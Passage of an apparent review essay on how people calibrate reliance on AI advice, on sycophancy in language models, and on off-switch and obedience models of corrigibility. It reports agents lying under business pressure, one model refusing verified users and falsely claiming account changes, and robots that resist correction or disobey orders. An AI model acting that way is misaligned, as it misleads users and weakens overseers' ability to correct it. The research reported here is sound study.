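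Omitting permission to lie from a prompt is therefore a weak safeguard when the task rewards lying. However, models differ greatly in how they respond to the same pressure, and a direct order can make even a fairly honest one lie. The bidding study and the resource game always gave agents a reason to lie, and none of the three studies gave agents permission without such a reason, so they can't show how much permission would matter by itself.

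Designers can also train the model to be more honest instead of changing its payoffs. In KnownLieBench, training for honesty reduced deception under the same business pressure. Instructions may be less dependable. When Ying and colleagues had agents revise their strategies after a session and told them not to lie, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made false claims in fewer of their turns. But they made between 5.3 and 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without this guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

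A sender with the same payoff as the receiver can still be wrong, and its message can change before it arrives, as happened with Sun and colleagues' agents. An agent that shares one party's interests may also have a reason to deceive another party. The customer-service agents in KnownLieBench had a reason to lie to customers because their instructions favored the company.

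## How well do people match their trust to a machine's reliability?

A machine with no reason to deceive anyone can still be wrong, so its users have to judge when to rely on it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two errors people make in this judgment. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that could help. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which pilots trusted an autopilot and didn't take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320.

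False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers don't allow for how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of engine faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of normal flights. If one flight in a thousand has a fault, about ten out of every eleven alarms are false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is right that most alarms are false, but it is ignoring useful evidence, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to about 9%.

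Lee and See's terms for how well trust matches capability apply to everyday software. Suppose a translation program is right 95% of the time on emails and 60% of the time on contracts. A user who expects 95% on both is well calibrated for emails but overtrusts the program with contracts. One who expects 80% on emails and 75% on contracts has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. A user who judges the program only as a whole lacks functional specificity. Trust has temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The crew of the Royal Majesty lacked this, since they kept trusting their navigation system after it failed.

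A person's general attitude to machines is a poor guide to how well they match their trust to a machine's reliability. In one study that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

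### Counting the four outcomes

Counting how often people agree with a machine isn't enough to measure good judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well. Some people who agree with the machine would also have given the same answer without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice. They count only cases where the first answer differs from the advice and the final answer matches one of the two.

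Suppose a user disagrees with the advice on 40 yes-or-no questions. The advice is right on 25 of them and the user is right on 15.

| First answer | Advice | User switches to the advice | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct acceptance: 20 | Underreliance: 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance: 9 | Correct rejection: 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate a separate score for each row:

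relative AI reliance = correct acceptances / cases where only the advice was right = 20/25 = 80%

relative self-reliance = correct rejections / cases where only the user was right = 6/15 = 40%

This user accepts 80% of the good advice but also 60% of the bad. Another user might accept 60% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, which is much better discrimination, meaning the ability to tell good advice from bad. Yet their accuracy would be almost the same, with 26 right answers for this user and 27 for the other. If a user's response bias shifted toward accepting advice of any kind, the first score would rise and the second would fall.

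In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

| Participants saw | Accepted good advice | Accepted bad advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 53.9% |
| Advice and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 56.3% |

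In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw only the advice rejected good advice almost as often as bad advice, so they barely discriminated between the two. Schemmer and colleagues nonetheless take the low acceptance of bad advice as a sign that participants could recognize it. Adding highlights widened the gap between the two rejection rates from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, though the rise in accepting good advice was only just significant.

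### Learning which assistant to trust

A more recent experiment replaced these one-line recommendations with conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much participants relied on the model.

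| After each conversation | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer | persuaded them 67% of the time | persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants got no feedback | persuaded them 38% of the time | persuaded them 48% of the time |

Without feedback, participants were no better at resisting a model that had always been wrong. The design made this hard because the first four conversations covered questions that each participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A model that was always right would therefore agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, and so would one that was always wrong. Participants couldn't judge the model by how often it agreed with them and could rely only on its arguments.

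Participants learned from feedback which model to trust, but not which of its claims to trust. In the first experiment, which included feedback, a model that had always been right moved participants' confidence toward its final answer by about 45 points out of 100, and by 46 when that answer was false. Language models face a similar risk when they follow a peer with a perfect record.

Jones and colleagues also compared language models with human advisers, again with feedback. The language models persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers, and a good record helped the language models more than it helped the humans. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

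### Confidence borrowed from a wrong answer

People can also decline to answer, and AI advice seems to make them much less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because language models trained on text seldom get them right. The model they used was almost always wrong.

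In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the last experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. The second experiment also measured confidence. Access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

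Some participants in the second experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. Average confidence in this group was 38 without AI and 74 with it. Participants with AI therefore mostly had good reason to answer, given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the advice.

That mistake was also more understandable than it looks from the figures. Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions that the model would get wrong, and stronger models got many of them right. Someone used to good answers about films had no particular reason to expect bad ones. The experiments show what happens when people unknowingly rely on AI for things it does badly, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

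Paying participants for accuracy made them ask for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and raised correct answers with AI from 10% to 17%. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so any drop in reliance would have helped. The payment may have made people more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### What people read into a machine's wording

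The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers often give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of accuracy for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

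To test discrimination, Steyvers and colleagues took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measured how often confidence was higher in the right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether the answers were right. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People therefore seem to have taken an explanation's length as a sign of competence, though length apparently didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

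Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. They did this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording and the probability happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers didn't improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. A warning is most useful to someone who has an alternative, such as another source or an expert to ask.

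How much people rely on a phrase can also depend on how confident the machine usually sounds. In *Rel-A.I.* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people play a trivia game with several AI agents. Players saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They relied on moderately confident phrases about 52% of the time when the agent usually sounded certain, and about 57% of the time when it usually sounded unsure.

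This shift can be sensible, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a risk. "Pretty sure" suggests doubt when an agent usually says it is certain, and unusual confidence when the agent is usually hesitant. The shift is an error only if both agents are equally accurate when they use the phrase. Participants couldn't check this because the game never showed them the answers.

Other influences on reliance are harder to justify. People relied on moderately confident phrases 58% to 60% of the time in mathematics and 50% to 53% of the time in law, religion and philosophy, perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation. A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" also raised reliance, but only by 1.7% on average. Zhou and colleagues report that reliance differed by 30% between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but this compares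 different people, so it doesn't show that a greeting can change reliance that much.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations from AI systems have mostly done less to help people rely on AI appropriately than many designers hoped. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites several studies in which explanations made reliance less appropriate. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that checking the explanations in earlier studies took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check them.

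In one experiment, people had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options, with an AI suggesting an answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In one version it also highlighted its route, and when it chose the wrong exit, the route went through a wall. Checking the highlighted route for walls is much quicker than solving a large maze.

The highlighting reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but it didn't noticeably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, up, right...") took more effort to follow and did no better than giving the answer alone. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

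People in these experiments therefore weighed the effort and value of checking much as a software agent should when deciding whether to run a test. But the maze is an unusually favorable case, because every wrong answer came with an error that anyone could see, whereas a language model can give a fluent explanation for a false claim.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

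### After a confident mistake

Jones and colleagues found that people at first relied heavily on the language model and reduced their reliance only after seeing errors. A run of correct answers mostly preserved existing trust. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which an overconfident system led people to make poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence had become accurate.

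It is partly rational for users to regain trust slowly after a system makes an error. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is overconfident. When it reports 99% confidence, it is wrong 1% of the time if it is well calibrated and 30% of the time if it is overconfident. An error at that confidence is 30 times as likely from an overconfident system, so a single error raises the user's estimate of the chance of overconfidence from 10% to 77%. Each correct answer afterward is only about 1.4 times as likely from a well-calibrated system (99% versus 70%), so it takes ten correct answers to bring the estimate back down to 10%.

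The calculation assumes that the system hasn't changed. If its developer has fixed the fault, the user should start with a fresh estimate, but would need some reason to believe the fix worked. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A user who understands why an error happened, and what the developer changed, doesn't have to wait for ten correct answers.

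A user who stops consulting the machine won't see those correct answers either. The user could instead keep recording its advice, without acting on it, on questions whose answers will become known.

### Better judgment or more caution?

An intervention that reduces overreliance may do so by making people reject good advice as well as bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that made people think harder, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. People accepted less bad advice but also less good advice, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarizes a test of three other interventions for users of language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make reliance more appropriate.

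Explanations can also lead people to follow an AI more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that highlighted features with explanations that showed similar examples. People who saw examples were better at switching to good advice but worse at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that used several kinds of data gave and explained separate advice for each kind. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more often. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have scored 75% by accepting all its advice.

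| Intervention | Source | What changed | Better discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each answer | Jones and colleagues | People relied less on models that had been wrong | Between models, but apparently not between one model's claims |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Estimates improved, decisions didn't | Yes |
| Highlighted route in a large maze | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Overreliance fell and accuracy rose | Yes |
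| Highlighted words | Schemmer and colleagues | People accepted more good advice and hardly more bad | Probably a little |
| Similar examples | *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style* | People accepted more advice of both kinds | No clear gain |
| Separate advice with explanations | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | People followed the AI more often | No |
| Making people think first | Buçinca and colleagues | People accepted less advice of both kinds | No clear gain |

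The interventions that improved discrimination gave people information about whether the advice was right, through known outcomes, the model's own probabilities or an error they could see. Changing response bias can still be useful. If a system is much more accurate than its users, following it more often will help them, and if its mistakes are dangerous, more caution may be worth some lost accuracy. But a designer needs to know the system's error rate to decide whether users should follow it more or less often, and that rate may change with the next model.

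### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

The overall record of people working with AI reflects these difficulties. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone.

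An earlier review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a shortfall of 0.23 in experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform the better partner when people were more accurate alone, and to do worse than the better partner when the AI was more accurate alone.

People can tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice fairly well and still make its results worse when the machine is accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a user overrides 6 of its 10 errors and 14 of its 90 correct answers. The user rejects 60% of the bad advice and only 16% of the good, but the final score falls from 90 to 82 because correct answers are so much more common than errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as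 to correct one.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person review every answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI teams came closer to outperforming the better of the two working alone when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are only correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for and screened the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

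### What carries over to trust between machines

Researchers can measure an AI agent's reliance on advice the same way they measure a person's, by recording its answer before and after the advice. Weng and colleagues and Song and colleagues did this in testing how language models respond to their peers. Any reviewer, human or AI, can make a more accurate agent's work worse even if it catches most of the errors, because false alarms can lead it to override correct answers.

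Feedback should matter to software agents too, but they may not retain it. People usually remember seeing an assistant fail, whereas many agents start each task with no memory of the last one. Their designers have to store the record and make sure the agent uses it, since an agent may ignore the record, as several models did in earlier experiments.

The findings about wording are less likely to apply between programs. A person has to infer a model's confidence from its wording, but one program can send another its internal probability as a number, and the receiver can correct that number using past results. This would avoid much of the information loss that Steyvers and colleagues measured between models and people, but a sender with a motive to mislead could exaggerate the number.

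Designers also can't assume that software agents will start out relying on AI as heavily as people do. In Chen's escape-room game, some models checked unfamiliar teammates about three times as often as others did. Agents also have no exact equivalent of people's reluctance to put effort into checking. They don't get tired, and they will limit their checks only if their training or instructions give them a reason to.

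## When should a machine give way to a person who disagrees?

A person who disputes a model's answer may be right or wrong, and the objection is often worded the same either way. A model that always gives way will abandon right answers, but it can't be corrected if it never does. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for siding with users regardless of the facts. It resembles the conformity that models show toward other models, except that a user may also have the right to tell the model what to do.

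### Judgment and willingness to yield

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models could tell corrections from mistakes. They asked each model questions about law, health, science and other subjects several times, and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then disputed up to 150 of the model's right answers, pushing for a wrong one, and up to 150 of its wrong answers, pushing for the right one. The user claimed expertise, named a textbook, repeated the demand or simply disagreed, but never gave an argument.

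Basta and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, to turn the two rates of concession into two separate measures:

sensitivity = z(rate when the user is right) − z(rate when the user is wrong)

criterion = −½ × [z(rate when the user is right) + z(rate when the user is wrong)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes right users from wrong ones, and it is zero if the model concedes equally often to both. The criterion measures response bias, and it is positive for a model that is reluctant to concede and negative for one that concedes readily.

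These are the results for Ministral 3 14B, a fairly small model from the company Mistral:

| What the user does | Concedes when the user is right | Concedes when the user is wrong | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks it to double-check | 39% | 11% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Disagrees | 83% | 53% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Keeps repeating an answer | 92% | 69% | 0.87 | −0.93 |
| Cites a textbook | 86% | 78% | 0.32 | −0.93 |

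In the first row, z is about −0.3 for 39% and −1.2 for 11%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.9 and a criterion of about 0.75. The published figures include a small correction for extreme rates. Repetition made the model yield far more often but hardly changed its ability to distinguish right users from wrong ones. A user who repeats an answer gives the model information that a request to double-check does not. This could have helped the model recognize a correction, but its sensitivity didn't rise. Citations, however, reduced its sensitivity.

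A criterion of zero isn't always best. If the two kinds of error are equally costly, the theory gives:

best criterion = ln(chance the user is wrong / chance the user is right) / sensitivity

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and users who are right 80% of the time, the best criterion is about −1.5. The model should accept 98% of corrections, even though it will also accept 86% of mistakes. If users are right only 10% of the time, the best criterion is 2.4, and the model should accept about 2% of corrections. Ministral's criterion shifts with the way users challenge it. It would suit users who are right about a third of the time when they ask for a double-check, 60% when they disagree and 70% when they keep repeating themselves. Part of that shift is reasonable, because someone who proposes a specific answer has probably thought about it.

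### Seven models under pressure

The models differed enormously in how readily they conceded.

| Model | User disagrees: concedes when right / wrong | Sensitivity | User cites a textbook: concedes when right / wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 40% / 3% | 1.63 | 70% / 14% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% / 4% | 1.64 | 67% / 14% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% / 53% | 0.89 | 86% / 78% | 0.32 |
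| Ministral 3 8B | 84% / 56% | 0.85 | 91% / 81% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 90% / 74% | 0.62 | 86% / 74% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% / 55% | 0.68 | 93% / 97% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | unreliable | 98% / 96% | unreliable |

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede and made four worse at telling whether the user was right. The user never said what the textbook contained, so the models had no content to check. But the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones should have judged better. More forceful wording made little difference overall, though it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

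The sensitivity scores depend partly on the questions. A model's consistently wrong answers probably come from harder questions than its right ones, so it may have been less able to recognize a correction to the wrong ones. The models asked for clarification in 17% of conversations, but the scripted user never answered. The results therefore apply to users who insist without explaining, and a model might do better with users who give reasons.

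In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them never made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations each, including Llama, which had abandoned almost every right answer under pressure. Ministral 3 3B made unauthorized changes mainly when the user claimed authority, in 36% of those conversations. Ministral 3 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the verified users and told 20% of them that it had made a change when it hadn't. Llama may have held firm because it had a clear rule and a fact it could check. It had neither when a user disputed an answer.

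### Why models go along with users

Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user was mistaken. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On a substantial share of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average, so training on those scores would reward a model for agreeing with the user's mistake.

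Users can also build a false assumption into a request without arguing for it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. Of 240 failures the researchers examined by hand, 57% included doubt in the reasoning, and about 12% involved invented evidence.

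Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat a user's assumption as a sign that the user wants agreement. This fits Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, which describes models that complied with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to challenge them. If so, a model can fail even when it judges the claim correctly. For example, a model asked for a supportive article may write one as an exercise in persuasion, but the user could still come away misinformed.

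*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen its assumption that the user wanted emotional support, its replies consistently became more validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user was right had no consistent effect. The study measured validation in social and personal conversations, so the results may not apply to factual disputes.

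### Making models push back without making them stubborn

Basta and colleagues instructed the model to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change the answer only if the check or a sound argument supported the change. They call this instruction evidence-gated revision. The table shows its effect when users claimed expertise.

| Model | Corrections accepted | Mistakes accepted | Sensitivity |
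|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 32% | 7% → 1% | 1.75 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 38% | 97% → 11% | unreliable → 0.93 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% → 87% | 62% → 78% | 0.84 → 0.33 |

GPT-6 Luna gave way less often but did not clearly get better at judging when it should. Llama improved the most, but it had been giving way to nearly everyone. A one-line warning not to simply agree with the user gave Llama a sensitivity of 0.98 when users claimed expertise, about the same as the longer instruction did. The longer instruction did better only when users cited textbooks.

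*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar conflict in methods that retrain a model or adjust its internal activity. When these methods reduced unsupported concessions, they often also made models less responsive to real evidence, because the two behaviors rely on overlapping parts of the network.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had more success by asking models to consider the opposite of what the user assumed. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often a model chose an answer when the user leaned toward it and when the user leaned away:

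score = log₁₀(share choosing it when the user favors it / share choosing it when the user opposes it)

A score of 0 means the user's leaning doesn't affect the model's answer, and a score of 1 means the model chooses an answer ten times as often when the user favors it. Scores generally rose as users expressed more certainty. Telling models not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired, making Llama 4 Scout more agreeable and Claude Haiku 4.5 more contrary.

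Their alternative used ten worked examples in which a model identified the user's assumption, considered what it would answer under the opposite assumption, and reasoned from general knowledge before answering. On contested debate questions, this brought most scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's score with the most certain users fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and tended to side against the user. Bhalla and Gligorić tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 with added evidence, and it still responded to that evidence.

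Some of the improvement from the worked examples may have come from the chance to reason first, since models without the examples had to answer in a single word. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a model's freedom to write before answering affects whether pushback makes it sycophantic or helps it correct itself. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones.

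### The off switch

People also object to what a machine is about to do. They may be wrong about the facts, but they usually know more than the machine about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a robot whose goal is to serve a person should let that person stop it. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the robot is unsure how much the plan is worth to them.

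A perfectly rational person allows the plan only if it is worth more than 0, so the robot never does worse by waiting for the person's decision. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one is worth -10. The table compares a person who never makes mistakes with one who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting, perfect person | Value of waiting, person wrong 20% of the time | Best choice with the second person |
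|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 | wait |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 | either |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | act |

In this example, the robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value follows a bell curve, then:

incentive to wait = variance of the robot's estimate × responsiveness of the person's choice to the plan's value − size of the expected value × chance that the person overrules the robot

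A robot's incentive to let a person switch it off grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the person's choices become more random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The rule works only if the robot correctly judges both its own reliability and the person's. Suppose it is 95% confident in plans that are good only 70% of the time, and the person is wrong 20% of the time. It will act and gain 4 on average, when waiting would have gained 5. A robot that is rightly 70% confident can make the same mistake if it thinks the person is wrong 40% of the time and the true figure is 5%. It will again gain 4, when waiting would have gained 6.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes, showed that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's rationality or values can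 resist correction even though it was designed to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may do better by not deferring, even to a rational person, when the two have different information. The person might stop a plan because they don't know something the robot knows.

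### Instructions that don't cover the situation

The person who wrote a robot's instructions may not be there to object. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated goal as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her instructions don't penalize it, and a robot that follows them literally may drive straight through it.

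Their method assumes that Alice chose instructions that would work well where she expected to use the robot:

chance of these instructions, given a true goal ∝ e^(β × how well the resulting behavior serves that goal in the expected setting)

Here β represents how good Alice is at writing instructions. She expected a setting without lava, so she could have written the same instructions whether she considered lava harmless or disastrous. The likelihood ratio between those two goals is 1, which means the instructions are no evidence for either. The robot then chooses a route that does well under the worst of the plausible goals, so it goes around the lava.

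In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took their instructions literally, even when they had no category for lava. They did worse when the software first sorted all terrain into familiar types, because it could mistake lava for the target. The method also makes a robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

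### When disobeying serves the person better

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person values. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. They proved that blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, the robot can infer the person's preferences from many orders, which reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, and follow those preferences instead of a mistaken order.

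This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car considers only speed and cost, but its passenger gets carsick on winding roads. The passenger keeps ordering a slower, more expensive route, and the car treats these orders as mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A designer who isn't sure which features matter to people should therefore include too many rather than too few.

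A robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With one method of inference, the robot would obey any single order that some set of preferences could justify. So if it often wouldn't have obeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check reduced the harm from missing features without worsening the performance of robots that had the right ones. It resembles the alarm in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, except that the robot responds by obeying instead of refusing to cooperate.

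Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are poor. The researchers assume that the person giving orders is the one the robot is supposed to serve. A support agent that deferred to anyone claiming to own an account would fail the real owner, so it has to establish who is asking before it defers.

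The case for deferring is also stronger when the person says "stop" than when the person says "go ahead". Suppose a robot is 95% sure that a plan is good, but a good plan gains only 1 and a bad one loses 100. The robot shouldn't act on its own, so it loses nothing by obeying an order to stop. If a person who is wrong 20% of the time tells it to go ahead, the plan still has a 1.3% chance of being bad, and the expected result is a loss of 0.31. If the person is wrong only 10% of the time, the robot should go ahead. This asymmetry depends on stopping being safe, which it isn't when a toddler can switch off a car in traffic.
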